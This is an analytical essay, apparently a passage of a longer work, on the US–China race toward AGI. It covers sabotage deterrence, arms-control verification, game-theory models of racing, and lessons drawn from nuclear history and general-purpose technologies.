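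Mazarr's greatest concern is escalation. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might also race harder, hoping to get far enough ahead to block an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce the danger by agreeing in advance what each stage of sabotage means, building data centres far from cities, and developing better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles.

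Quiet sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent, because deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and quiet sabotage is meant to look like bad luck. A laboratory that blames its own software for a failed training run loses time but gets no warning to hold back.

Mazarr also argues that the nuclear comparison is backwards. The superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas this scheme works only if striking first is effective. That seems the most damaging objection, because better spying and clearer rules would not remove it. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr's plan assumes gradual progress, though, and Mazarr concedes that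 a single sharp threshold could change everything.

### Why arms control is hard for AI

Inspections could replace sabotage if states accepted them, but Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND volume, explain why states may refuse. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian, and when the technology is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspecting a nuclear power station, for example, reveals little about a country's tanks. AI used for deliveries may look just like AI used for drone attacks, and checking it could expose military and commercial secrets across the country. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for arms control when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated in this way.

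One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Deployment choices have made military technology distinguishable from civilian technology before. In the 1960s states deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s observers could tell them apart, because armed forces had put missiles in buried silos to survive an attack while space agencies kept their rockets above ground.

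A state that wanted to cheat could leave off the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel would fail if the gains from cheating were large enough. The cartel can work only if reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its adversaries, so the proposal assumes that Fearon is roughly right.

Katzke and Futerman use the same theory and agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it does not exist. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Another difficulty is that the companies with the largest data centres also sell AI to the public, so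 an inspector might struggle to tell whether a training run was for superintelligence or a commercial chatbot.

### The race as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race to AGI or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice. The numbers are invented, and the same table applies to the other state's choice.

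| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A state should race if it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back, but not if it thinks the probability is 70 percent.

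This is a trust dilemma. If both states hold back, neither gains by changing its choice alone, and the same is true if both race, so both outcomes are equilibria. Each state would prefer that both hold back, but fear that the other will race can lead both to race.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by holding back. Inspections that only reassured each state about the other would no longer help. An agreement would need penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs.

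Katzke and Futerman argue that states deciding whether to race are actually in a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race assume, then rivals have reason to attack the project, and losing control of the system would be disastrous. Success would also give a few people enormous power at home. These risks make racing alone less valuable than it looks, so moderately good inspections may be enough to keep both states out of the race. In the worked game, inspections would only have to raise confidence from 60 to 70 percent.

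The third danger may not deter the people who decide whether to race. A president who expects to control the superintelligence might count the extra power as a benefit, so a race that is a trust dilemma for the country could still be a prisoner's dilemma for its leader.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears its rival could race despite knowing the risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build theirs anyway. If they put the chance of China building one at only 5 percent, they would hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a state's choice can change the probability it is based on.

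RAND's models are less optimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

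*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. If the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic model assumes that exactly one country is certain to build AGI, so it can represent an agreement to develop at the normal pace but not an agreement to stop.

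A similar assumption helps explain why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion than Root. In that model a catastrophe harms every state equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Greater danger therefore does not slow the race. In the worked game, however, both states can hold back. Subtracting 1 from both states' payoffs in the three outcomes where at least one of them races lowers the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back from two-thirds to a half. Shared danger can therefore encourage restraint when every state can really choose it.

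The worked game also treats the two states as identical, though real rivals differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for a leader that can pause from a position of strength and a laggard tempted to cut corners to catch up. It finds cost thresholds above which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest.

The earlier arguments can all be expressed as changes to the game's four original numbers. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed state can survive coming second, holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rivals would sabotage a lone racer, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 3. If Brundage is right about carelessness, a race between both might be worth 1 instead of 2. Any one of these changes lowers the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back from two-thirds to a half. With all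 three, holding back is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does. But in the original game, raising the value of racing alone from 3 to 5 would make racing the better choice whatever the rival does.

Officials can use calculations like these to see which of their beliefs determine a decision, and how much a belief would have to change to reverse it. The calculations cannot establish whether the prize for racing alone is 3 or 5. Two advisers could agree on the algebra and still recommend opposite policies, because one expects a strategic monopoly and the other expects only a few years of strong growth in the software industry. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about what AI can do and how quickly states have turned earlier inventions into power.

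## How historical analogies are drawn and tested

An adviser who wants to know how long a lead in AI would last may ask how long earlier technological leads lasted. This is reasoning by historical analogy. Two cases share one feature and the earlier case also had a second, so the later case will probably have the second too. For example, one could argue that AI will lead to an arms race because nuclear fission did, and both are scientific breakthroughs with military uses. The inference is only as good as the link between the two features. X-rays were also a breakthrough with military uses, since army surgeons used them to find bullets, but they led to no arms race.

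The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that this weakness lies in the logic of analogy itself, which is the same whether somebody is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding to invade Iraq. Many scholars also fault policymakers for using the past selectively and uncritically, according to Brookings (2016), an American think tank. Policymakers' favourite comparison is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. Brookings thinks this comparison tends to obscure more than it clarifies. Careful study helps, but it seldom settles a policy question. FPRI (2016), another think tank, points out that historians rarely agree on a single interpretation of the past and that two situations almost always differ.

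### What leaders use analogies for

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use history to think through decisions as well as to defend those they have already made, and tests this on the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Many of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had the Korean War in mind. In 1950 the United States had sent troops to defend South Korea against an invasion from the communist North. The troops saved the South, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border.

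Khong identifies six tasks that an analogy can help with. In 1965 the Korean comparison offered an answer for each:

- Defining the situation: North Vietnam was attacking a neighbour, so this was not a civil war.
- Judging the stakes: a communist victory would encourage aggression elsewhere.
- Finding a course of action: the United States should send troops.
- Estimating the chance of success: it was good, because South Korea had survived.
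- Judging whether the action was right: defending the victim of an invasion was just.
- Spotting dangers: attacking the North too hard could bring China in again.

The last task is important for Khong's evidence. Fear of communism can explain why Johnson intervened, but not why he chose gradual bombing and a stepwise build-up of troops over a much heavier attack. The Korean analogy explains both. Khong also found, from records of private meetings and interviews with former officials, that officials reasoned from Korea even when they had no public to persuade. However, they still had to persuade each other, and Johnson had another reason to keep the war small, since a bigger one could have endangered his social programme in Congress. So the Korean analogy probably shaped the decision, but it is hard to say how much.

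George Ball, a senior official, instead compared the American war in Vietnam to the French one, which France had lost after a defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He warned that the United States could fail in the same way. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, examined the French case in a memorandum and concluded that America's position was much better. Many of the differences Bundy saw were real, but Ball's analogy was the better guide to how the war ended.

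Something similar could happen during Mitre's imagined call from the AI laboratory. An official who thinks of the new model as another atomic bomb may already have opinions on all six points, including the view that the government should take over the project.

### Neustadt and May's procedure

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, tried to slow this process down. In *Thinking in Time* (1986) they complained that officials in a crisis went straight to the question of what to do. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes their main methods, and the history office of NASA, the American space agency, has published a checklist based on the book. The core of it is as follows:

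1. Separate what is known, what is unclear and what people only presume.
2. When somebody offers an analogy, list the likenesses and differences between the two cases. May advised further discussion unless the list had at least three of each.
3. Ask "What is the story?" before "What is the problem?", and draw a timeline of the issue.
4. Put odds on the outcomes you expect, and ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

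A timeline would have helped Jimmy Carter's administration in 1979, when it discovered a Soviet military unit in Cuba and treated it as a new threat. According to The New York Review of Books, the government had forgotten about the unit. When the Soviet ambassador heard this explanation, he did not expect anyone in the Kremlin to believe it.

Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy's advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn Kennedy against a sudden strike. They also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped both as less instructive. The case is weak evidence for Neustadt and May's procedure, since they wrote the procedure down more than twenty years later and chose a crisis that had ended well. Nobody seems to know how many groups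 compared cases as carefully and still decided badly.

The procedure is easy to try on AI. Suppose officials want to know whether they could limit the spread of dangerous AI by controlling the chips it needs, much as governments control uranium. Someone compares AI to nuclear weapons in 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects many of the likenesses and differences that scholars have noticed, and the table includes several of them.

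| Step | AI in late 2026 and nuclear weapons in 1945 |
|---|---|
| Known | Companies build the leading models, and have stronger ones than they sell. Training them takes large numbers of advanced chips. |
| Unclear | How far secret foreign programmes have got. How much computing power future advances will need. |
| Presumed | Being first brings lasting power. Dangerous models will always need scarce chips. |
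| Likenesses | Both came from scientific breakthroughs. Both have civilian and military uses. Both depend on a physical input that few can supply. |
| Differences | A state built the bomb, but companies build AI. Anyone with a model's files can copy it. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. The world saw Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable event. |

The list passes May's test, but the number of entries matters less than their relevance to the decision. For chip controls, it matters much more that people can copy a trained model than that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs. The controls might stop a country from training its own model, but they would do much less once somebody had stolen or published one. If officials were asking whether the public would support an international agreement, Hiroshima would be the most relevant entry.

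It also helps to ask what new evidence would weaken the comparison between chips and uranium. If a small laboratory matched the leading companies with a hundredth of their computing power, that would undermine the presumption that advanced AI depends on scarce chips, which is the basis for most of the comparison.

The date chosen for the comparison also affects the result. A comparison with June 1945, when few people outside the project knew about the bomb, would remove Hiroshima from the list of differences. The nuclear arsenals of the 1960s could do catastrophic harm on a global scale, which scholars often cite as a similarity with AI, but in 1945 the United States had only a handful of bombs.

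### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. The search terms combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. After Hatz added some works found in reference lists, the final set contained 43.

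Hatz sorts them into four problem areas.

- Early development and governance: scholars study how scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. They differ over secrecy. One finds that physicists' attempts at it had at best limited success, another that spies undermined it, and a third that it harmed deliberation and trust.
- International security: this is where Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of mutual assured AI malfunction belongs. Most of these scholars would not call competition in AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many other uses, but they accept that military AI could cause one.
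- International institutions and agreements: many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress its limits. Inspectors can keep track of nuclear material more easily than of software that changes every few months.
- Domestic safety regulation: the model here is usually nuclear power. Under one proposal, developers would have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. Hatz finds this newer group of works fairly optimistic.

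The nuclear analogy is several analogies, so showing that AI is unlike a bomb does not show that it is unlike a power station. Earlier works mostly drew on the 1940s, while more recent ones often draw on the later history of treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so fast that the most relevant analogy changes before researchers can finish studying it.

The review's central finding is that the nuclear analogy is useful in three ways, even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. Scholars borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry more precisely. They take warnings from policies that failed, or that would fail if applied to AI. They also point to radical proposals from the 1940s, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, to show that governments can take very ambitious ideas seriously.

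The inclusion rules make a favourable finding likely. An essay arguing that nuclear history offers no lessons for AI would probably make no recommendations based on it, so Hatz would have left it out. The introduction cites critics of the analogy, but most of the 43 works are by people who found the comparison worth making. They are good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but they can't reliably show whether scholars should use it.

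### Can the analogy fail?

Differences alone do not refute an analogy. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. If two cases matched in every respect, they would be identical. Hatz goes further and counts it as a valuable lesson to discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. We then learn what to copy or avoid if the cases are alike, and that copying would be a mistake if they are not. By that standard the comparison succeeds whatever anyone discovers about AI, so its success is uninformative.

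Analysts can test each lesson of an analogy separately. "Mutual assured AI malfunction" is a useful name for a situation in which rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects, even if that situation differs from the nuclear standoff. But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that it would be stable, and that prediction depends on the resemblance. The nuclear standoff was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. If Mazarr is right that the AI version depends on an effective first strike, it lacks that source of stability, and the nuclear comparison makes it sound safer than it is.

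Warnings from past failures need an even closer likeness, because they apply only if the cause of the failure is present again. Suppose the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. Its failure would then be a good warning against an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead, but a poor one against a treaty between equals. The lesson that nuclear inspections would not work on software relies instead on a difference between the two technologies, but anyone who understands software could work that out without studying nuclear history.

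Hatz's claim is strongest when analogies are used to widen the range of policies people consider. A planner can take an idea from any source, even fiction, however different that source is from the present. But the fact that statesmen once discussed a proposal is no reason to think it would work now. In the same years, some prominent people also discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. History can add both ideas to the list of options, but the planner needs other evidence to choose between them.

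### Other comparisons for AI and their effects

Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), and only one of them is to nuclear weapons. He groups them by what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is used for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what its side effects are (a pollutant). Most are not historical, but they influence policy much as historical analogies do, by drawing attention to some problems and away from others. Others have since made further classifications, and Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes one that a scholar developed partly in conversation with language models.

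Maas gives several examples of how the choice of analogy has had consequences or could have them. The American armed forces gained a larger role in cybersecurity by treating the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea. A company may escape liability for its chatbot's false statements if American courts treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may have to pay if they treat it as an author. The wrong category can also outlast the technology it was meant for. American export rules of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that took too little account of how fast computers were improving, which is a risk for any fixed threshold in AI policy.

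It is hard to tell from such examples how much of the effect was due to the comparison. The armed forces may have talked about cyberspace because they already wanted a role in it. An experiment can isolate the comparison's effect, and Maas reports one from 2011 about crime. Most participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher law enforcement. A smaller majority of those who read about it as a "virus" also favoured law enforcement, but this group gave more weight to measures resembling public health.

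That experiment used ordinary participants and a familiar subject. Metaphors might affect opinions about AI more, since people have had less time to form those opinions, or affect officials who work on AI every day less. A researcher could test this by giving randomly chosen officials the same briefing on an AI system, with a comparison to nuclear weapons in some copies and to electricity in others, and then asking what they would do. *From tools to thieves* (2025) instead studies the metaphors that members of the public choose themselves, partly because people often struggle to put their views of AI into words. This is a good way to learn what people think, but if those who call AI a thief also want stricter rules, they may have wanted the rules before they chose the metaphor.

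### Why a single case proves so little

Even a well-chosen analogy usually rests on one past case. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, acknowledge this problem. They attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Each of these four causes could be present or absent, which gives sixteen possible combinations, and the case shows only one of them. Nobody can tell from that case alone whether the plan would have survived with less secrecy.

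Isolating the effect of government secrecy in the 1940s would require a version of the decade that differed only in how much governments kept secret. Toby Ord, another scholar in Hatz's review, notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Historians can partly make up for this by tracing a decision through the documents, as Khong did for Vietnam, to see which considerations influenced it. A single case can also disprove a universal claim. South Africa, for example, refutes the claim that no country would ever give up nuclear weapons.

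People also tend to choose cases because of how they turned out, which can make a common event look like a cause. Suppose a planner wants to know whether a serious accident makes governments regulate a technology, and finds that five of six regulated technologies had an accident first. Suppose also that governments never regulated another 24 technologies, and 20 of those had accidents too. Governments then regulated 5 of the 25 technologies that had accidents and 1 of the 5 that did not. Both rates are 20 percent, so accidents made no difference in this invented example. A planner who studies only famous regulations, or only famous surprises like those in Chorev and Predd's article, can easily make this mistake.

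The remedy is to compare several cases, chosen by a rule set before looking at the outcomes. A planner interested in arms control might take every weapon since 1900 that at least two great powers formally discussed banning, and ask the same questions about each. This rule would include forgotten failures as well as famous treaties. Some of the works in Hatz's review compare nuclear technology with others, such as aviation and biotechnology, and look for common patterns.

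Choosing analogies by a rule works less well when there are few historical cases. War on the Rocks (2017) counts at most 13 cases of a new nuclear power emerging, and concludes that the choice of analogy "inevitably drives conclusions". The cases also affect one another. Diplomats who negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s knew how earlier proposals had failed, so the treaty is not an independent trial of the same idea. A rule can also select only from technologies that have existed. If AI becomes able to do its own research, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, it will differ from every earlier invention in a way that may matter more than all the similarities.

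Rival analogies can at least be used to make different predictions, which is the purpose of Neustadt and May's advice about odds. At most 13 countries acquired nuclear weapons in about seventy years, while electricity spread almost everywhere. Someone who expects the most advanced AI to spread like nuclear weapons should bet that only a few actors will be able to build it in 2035, and someone who expects it to spread like electricity should bet on dozens. The foreign-policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey were almost evenly divided on this question.

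## What past technologies suggest about AI

Most of the historical case studies written for AI policy are about either nuclear weapons or general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. A few governments built nuclear weapons in secret and then argued over them, while general-purpose technologies have uses in almost every industry and took decades to spread. A government will prepare quite differently depending on which kind of case it learns from.

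### Keeping the bomb secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hitting an atom released more than one new neutron, those could hit more atoms, and the energy released would grow explosively. Szilard told few people and took out a secret British patent on the idea in 1934. People worried about AI have cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and made it less dangerous. Katja Grace checked the story in a 72-page report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, using published histories, original documents and two interviews. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had separately vetted them.

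Szilard's patent achieved little. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says Szilard meant it to interest British officials, but they ignored it. Their response was partly understandable, because in 1934 nobody knew of a reaction that would release the extra neutrons. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks people see him as purely visionary only when they leave out his wrong ideas.

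In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The idea of a chain reaction was then easy to reach. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. Leo Szilard asked physicists not to publish on the subject. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused, and on 22 April 1939 his team published a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction would work. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

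Physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only a year or so after that, as Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts. By then Szilard had persuaded Fermi to hold back results on graphite, a material for reactors, and had stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Grace concludes that this secrecy probably slowed the German project, though it may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. This is the weakest step in the study because it requires guessing what German physicists would have done with papers they never saw. They might have missed them, just as Soviet scientists overlooked for three years the paper in which American physicists openly reported discovering neptunium, which decays into plutonium.

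Szilard could keep the chain reaction to himself for five years because hardly anyone else was close to it. An AI company is less likely to keep a new training method to itself for that long if its rivals are working on the same problem. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries of weaknesses in internet cryptography look more like the case of the three physicists who had the same idea in the same week.

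The companies revealed that the weaknesses exist, even though they did not describe their methods. Ord argues that one of the most important nuclear secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments hesitated to pay for a project that might fail. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. A laboratory that announces it has a million AI programmers would likewise show its rivals that money spent on the same goal would not be wasted.

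Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing in journals. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project. The second release omitted a sentence about an unexpected problem with reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

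Ord asks what it took to build the bomb and why the countries that tried fared so differently, which is a broader question than Grace's. Ord relies mainly on histories of the bomb, particularly Richard Rhodes's, and on official figures for spending and labour. All five major powers that Ord considers (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union) tried to build one during the Second World War, which makes it possible to compare their efforts.

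A government can receive a warning and still fail to act on it. Szilard's letter, signed by Albert Einstein, reached President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, but the resulting committee was poorly funded and managed. In 1941 British scientists sent it a report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The head of the committee, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, eventually flew over to ask why nobody had replied, and helped persuade the people who could act. The United States then spent over a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. Wellerstein doubts that the Einstein letter changed when the bomb was built. For officials taking Mitre's call from the laboratory, Briggs is the more useful precedent, because the information had arrived and one official kept it from going further.

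Ord's best-known lesson comes from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb projects. A Soviet agent passed on a summary of the British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, had supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Ord infers that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak within two months to two years. Rivals would then be just behind, leaving almost no time to spare for safety. Developers of very powerful AI should therefore make it safe as they build it, instead of planning to do so at the end.

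Ord raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, with help from Communist sympathisers who may have no modern equivalent. A bigger problem is that leaking ideas does not necessarily mean losing the lead. Ord's table dates the first Soviet bomb to 1949, four years after the American one and almost four years after Fuchs's description. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took until 1952. Ideas were a small part of the job, since scientific work made up only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 percent, most of it for enormous factories.

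So Ord's warning applies fully to AI only if AI has nothing like those factories. Large data centres may be AI's equivalent for a rival who has stolen a training method, but they matter less to one who has stolen the trained model. Stealing the model is more like stealing finished bombs, except that the thief can make copies. The advice to work on safety early seems right in either case, because nobody can know beforehand how long a lead will last.

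### Controlling the bomb by agreement

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own the world's nuclear raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, use the plan to ask whether leaders will put aside narrow interests when a technology threatens everyone. They rely mainly on historians' accounts of the years 1944 to 1951.

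International control of the bomb was a radical idea, and it got a hearing partly because of timing. The bomb appeared suddenly at the end of a catastrophic war, and people had seen what it did to two cities. Scientists had warned of an arms race before Hiroshima and organised to lobby afterwards. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, pressed the secretary of war to plan for international control, and even some generals liked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that some supporters were firm believers in national power. Their backing helped make the idea official policy, but it depended on a deal in which America gave up very little. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, abandoned international control once his preferred terms had failed.

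The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Inspections were the other great difficulty, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival.

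American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the following year. Domestic politics made things worse. President Harry Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress, and the scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over an American atomic energy law.

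Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. That judgement depends heavily on the claim that Stalin would have refused any acceptable deal, where they admit their evidence is thinnest. Part of that evidence is the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko's recollection forty years later. A single case also can't show which of the plan's problems would have made it fail on its own.

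A later success, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, offers a little guidance. Most states agreed under it not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., RAND, 2025) compares the treaty with the Baruch Plan. In Hatz's summary, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance, but by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains why they were worried. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and that its cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. Only four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) ever built one.

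Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the great powers are unlikely to reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what "AI stability" would be and see some benefit in restraint. The historian Röhrlich adds, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, that the non-proliferation system used the tools states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

Mutual vulnerability is a plausible explanation for the 1968 treaty, but comparing 1968 with 1946 can't isolate its effect, because Stalin had died in the meantime and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The treaty was also unfair. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them, yet nearly every state eventually joined. An agreement that locks in an advantage can evidently succeed if the strongest rivals share that advantage. An AI treaty that suited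 Washington and Beijing might therefore succeed even if other countries disliked it.

The treaty also came 23 years after Hiroshima, and it relied on a feature of nuclear weapons that AI may lack. Once a country can survive an attack and strike back, extra bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would cease to be useful. Two governments with advanced AI might therefore never feel secure enough to stop building more.

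### Technologies that spread slowly

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks how industrial revolutions have let one great power overtake another. Ding argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely across its economy. This takes decades and depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure: the schools, standards and links between universities and companies that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. An older theory instead credits early dominance of the most important new industries and the profits it brings.

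Ding tests the two theories on three periods by checking when each period's technology raised productivity, whether the rising country's advantage lay in inventing or spreading it, and how many industries benefited.

- In the first industrial revolution, the older theory points to Britain's cotton mills. Ding gives more weight to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more people who could build, install and repair machines.
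- Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, yet it was the United States that overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding's explanation is that Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, and trained mechanical engineers in large numbers to use them.
- In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and in parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It never did. The United States trained more software engineers and put computers to work in more of its economy.

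The German case is the most informative because the two theories predict different winners, and the older theory's prediction is wrong. But there are only three cases, and the United States also had a huge home market and abundant raw materials, which could help explain its success. Deciding which technologies were "general-purpose" also requires judgment, and is easier when one already knows how they turned out.

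Ding's theory explains long-run economic leadership. A state could lose that contest and still win a war in the meantime, so the theory does not directly answer Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear a sudden military advantage. General-purpose technologies have had military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for commerce, but European navies soon used it to reach countries they could not reach before.

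AI could also ease the bottleneck in Ding's theory, the supply of engineers. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system that can do a programmer's work can help with its own installation. A country short of engineers might then catch up faster than history suggests. It would still need managers willing to reorganise their companies around AI, and laws that allow them to do so.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, reaches a similar view of AI by studying arms control. Dumbacher argues that the best predictors of how states would try to control AGI are information technologies, which do not physically destroy anything themselves and have military effects only when somebody connects them to weapons or infrastructure. The evidence is a comparison of nine technologies. Aviation, chemical and biological agents, spaceflight and nuclear fission are "kinetic", and all led to binding treaties.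 Autonomous weapons have so far led only to a political declaration. For the non-kinetic technologies, Dumbacher finds a body that coordinates radio frequencies, some non-binding United Nations recommendations on cyber operations, and nothing on automation.

Dumbacher suggests that leaders feel less urgency about harms they cannot see, and that inspectors have usually relied on tests and weapons they could observe or count. AGI would probably be subject to norms and regulations, and strategists should learn from the weak record of controlling cyberattacks instead of hoping for another nuclear treaty.

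This argument depends largely on how the technologies are classified, and some of the classifications are questionable. Precision-guided missiles are listed under automation, a non-kinetic technology, even though they are kinetic weapons. The arrangements for non-kinetic technologies are not all informal, since the rules for radio frequencies are binding international law. Even if these cases are reclassified, the contrast remains, because states have found it much easier to limit bombs and poisons than software.

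### Opposite advice

The two groups of cases support different policies. The table simplifies the advice, and few of these scholars would endorse it without qualification.

| | If AI is like the bomb | If AI is like electricity |
|---|---|---|
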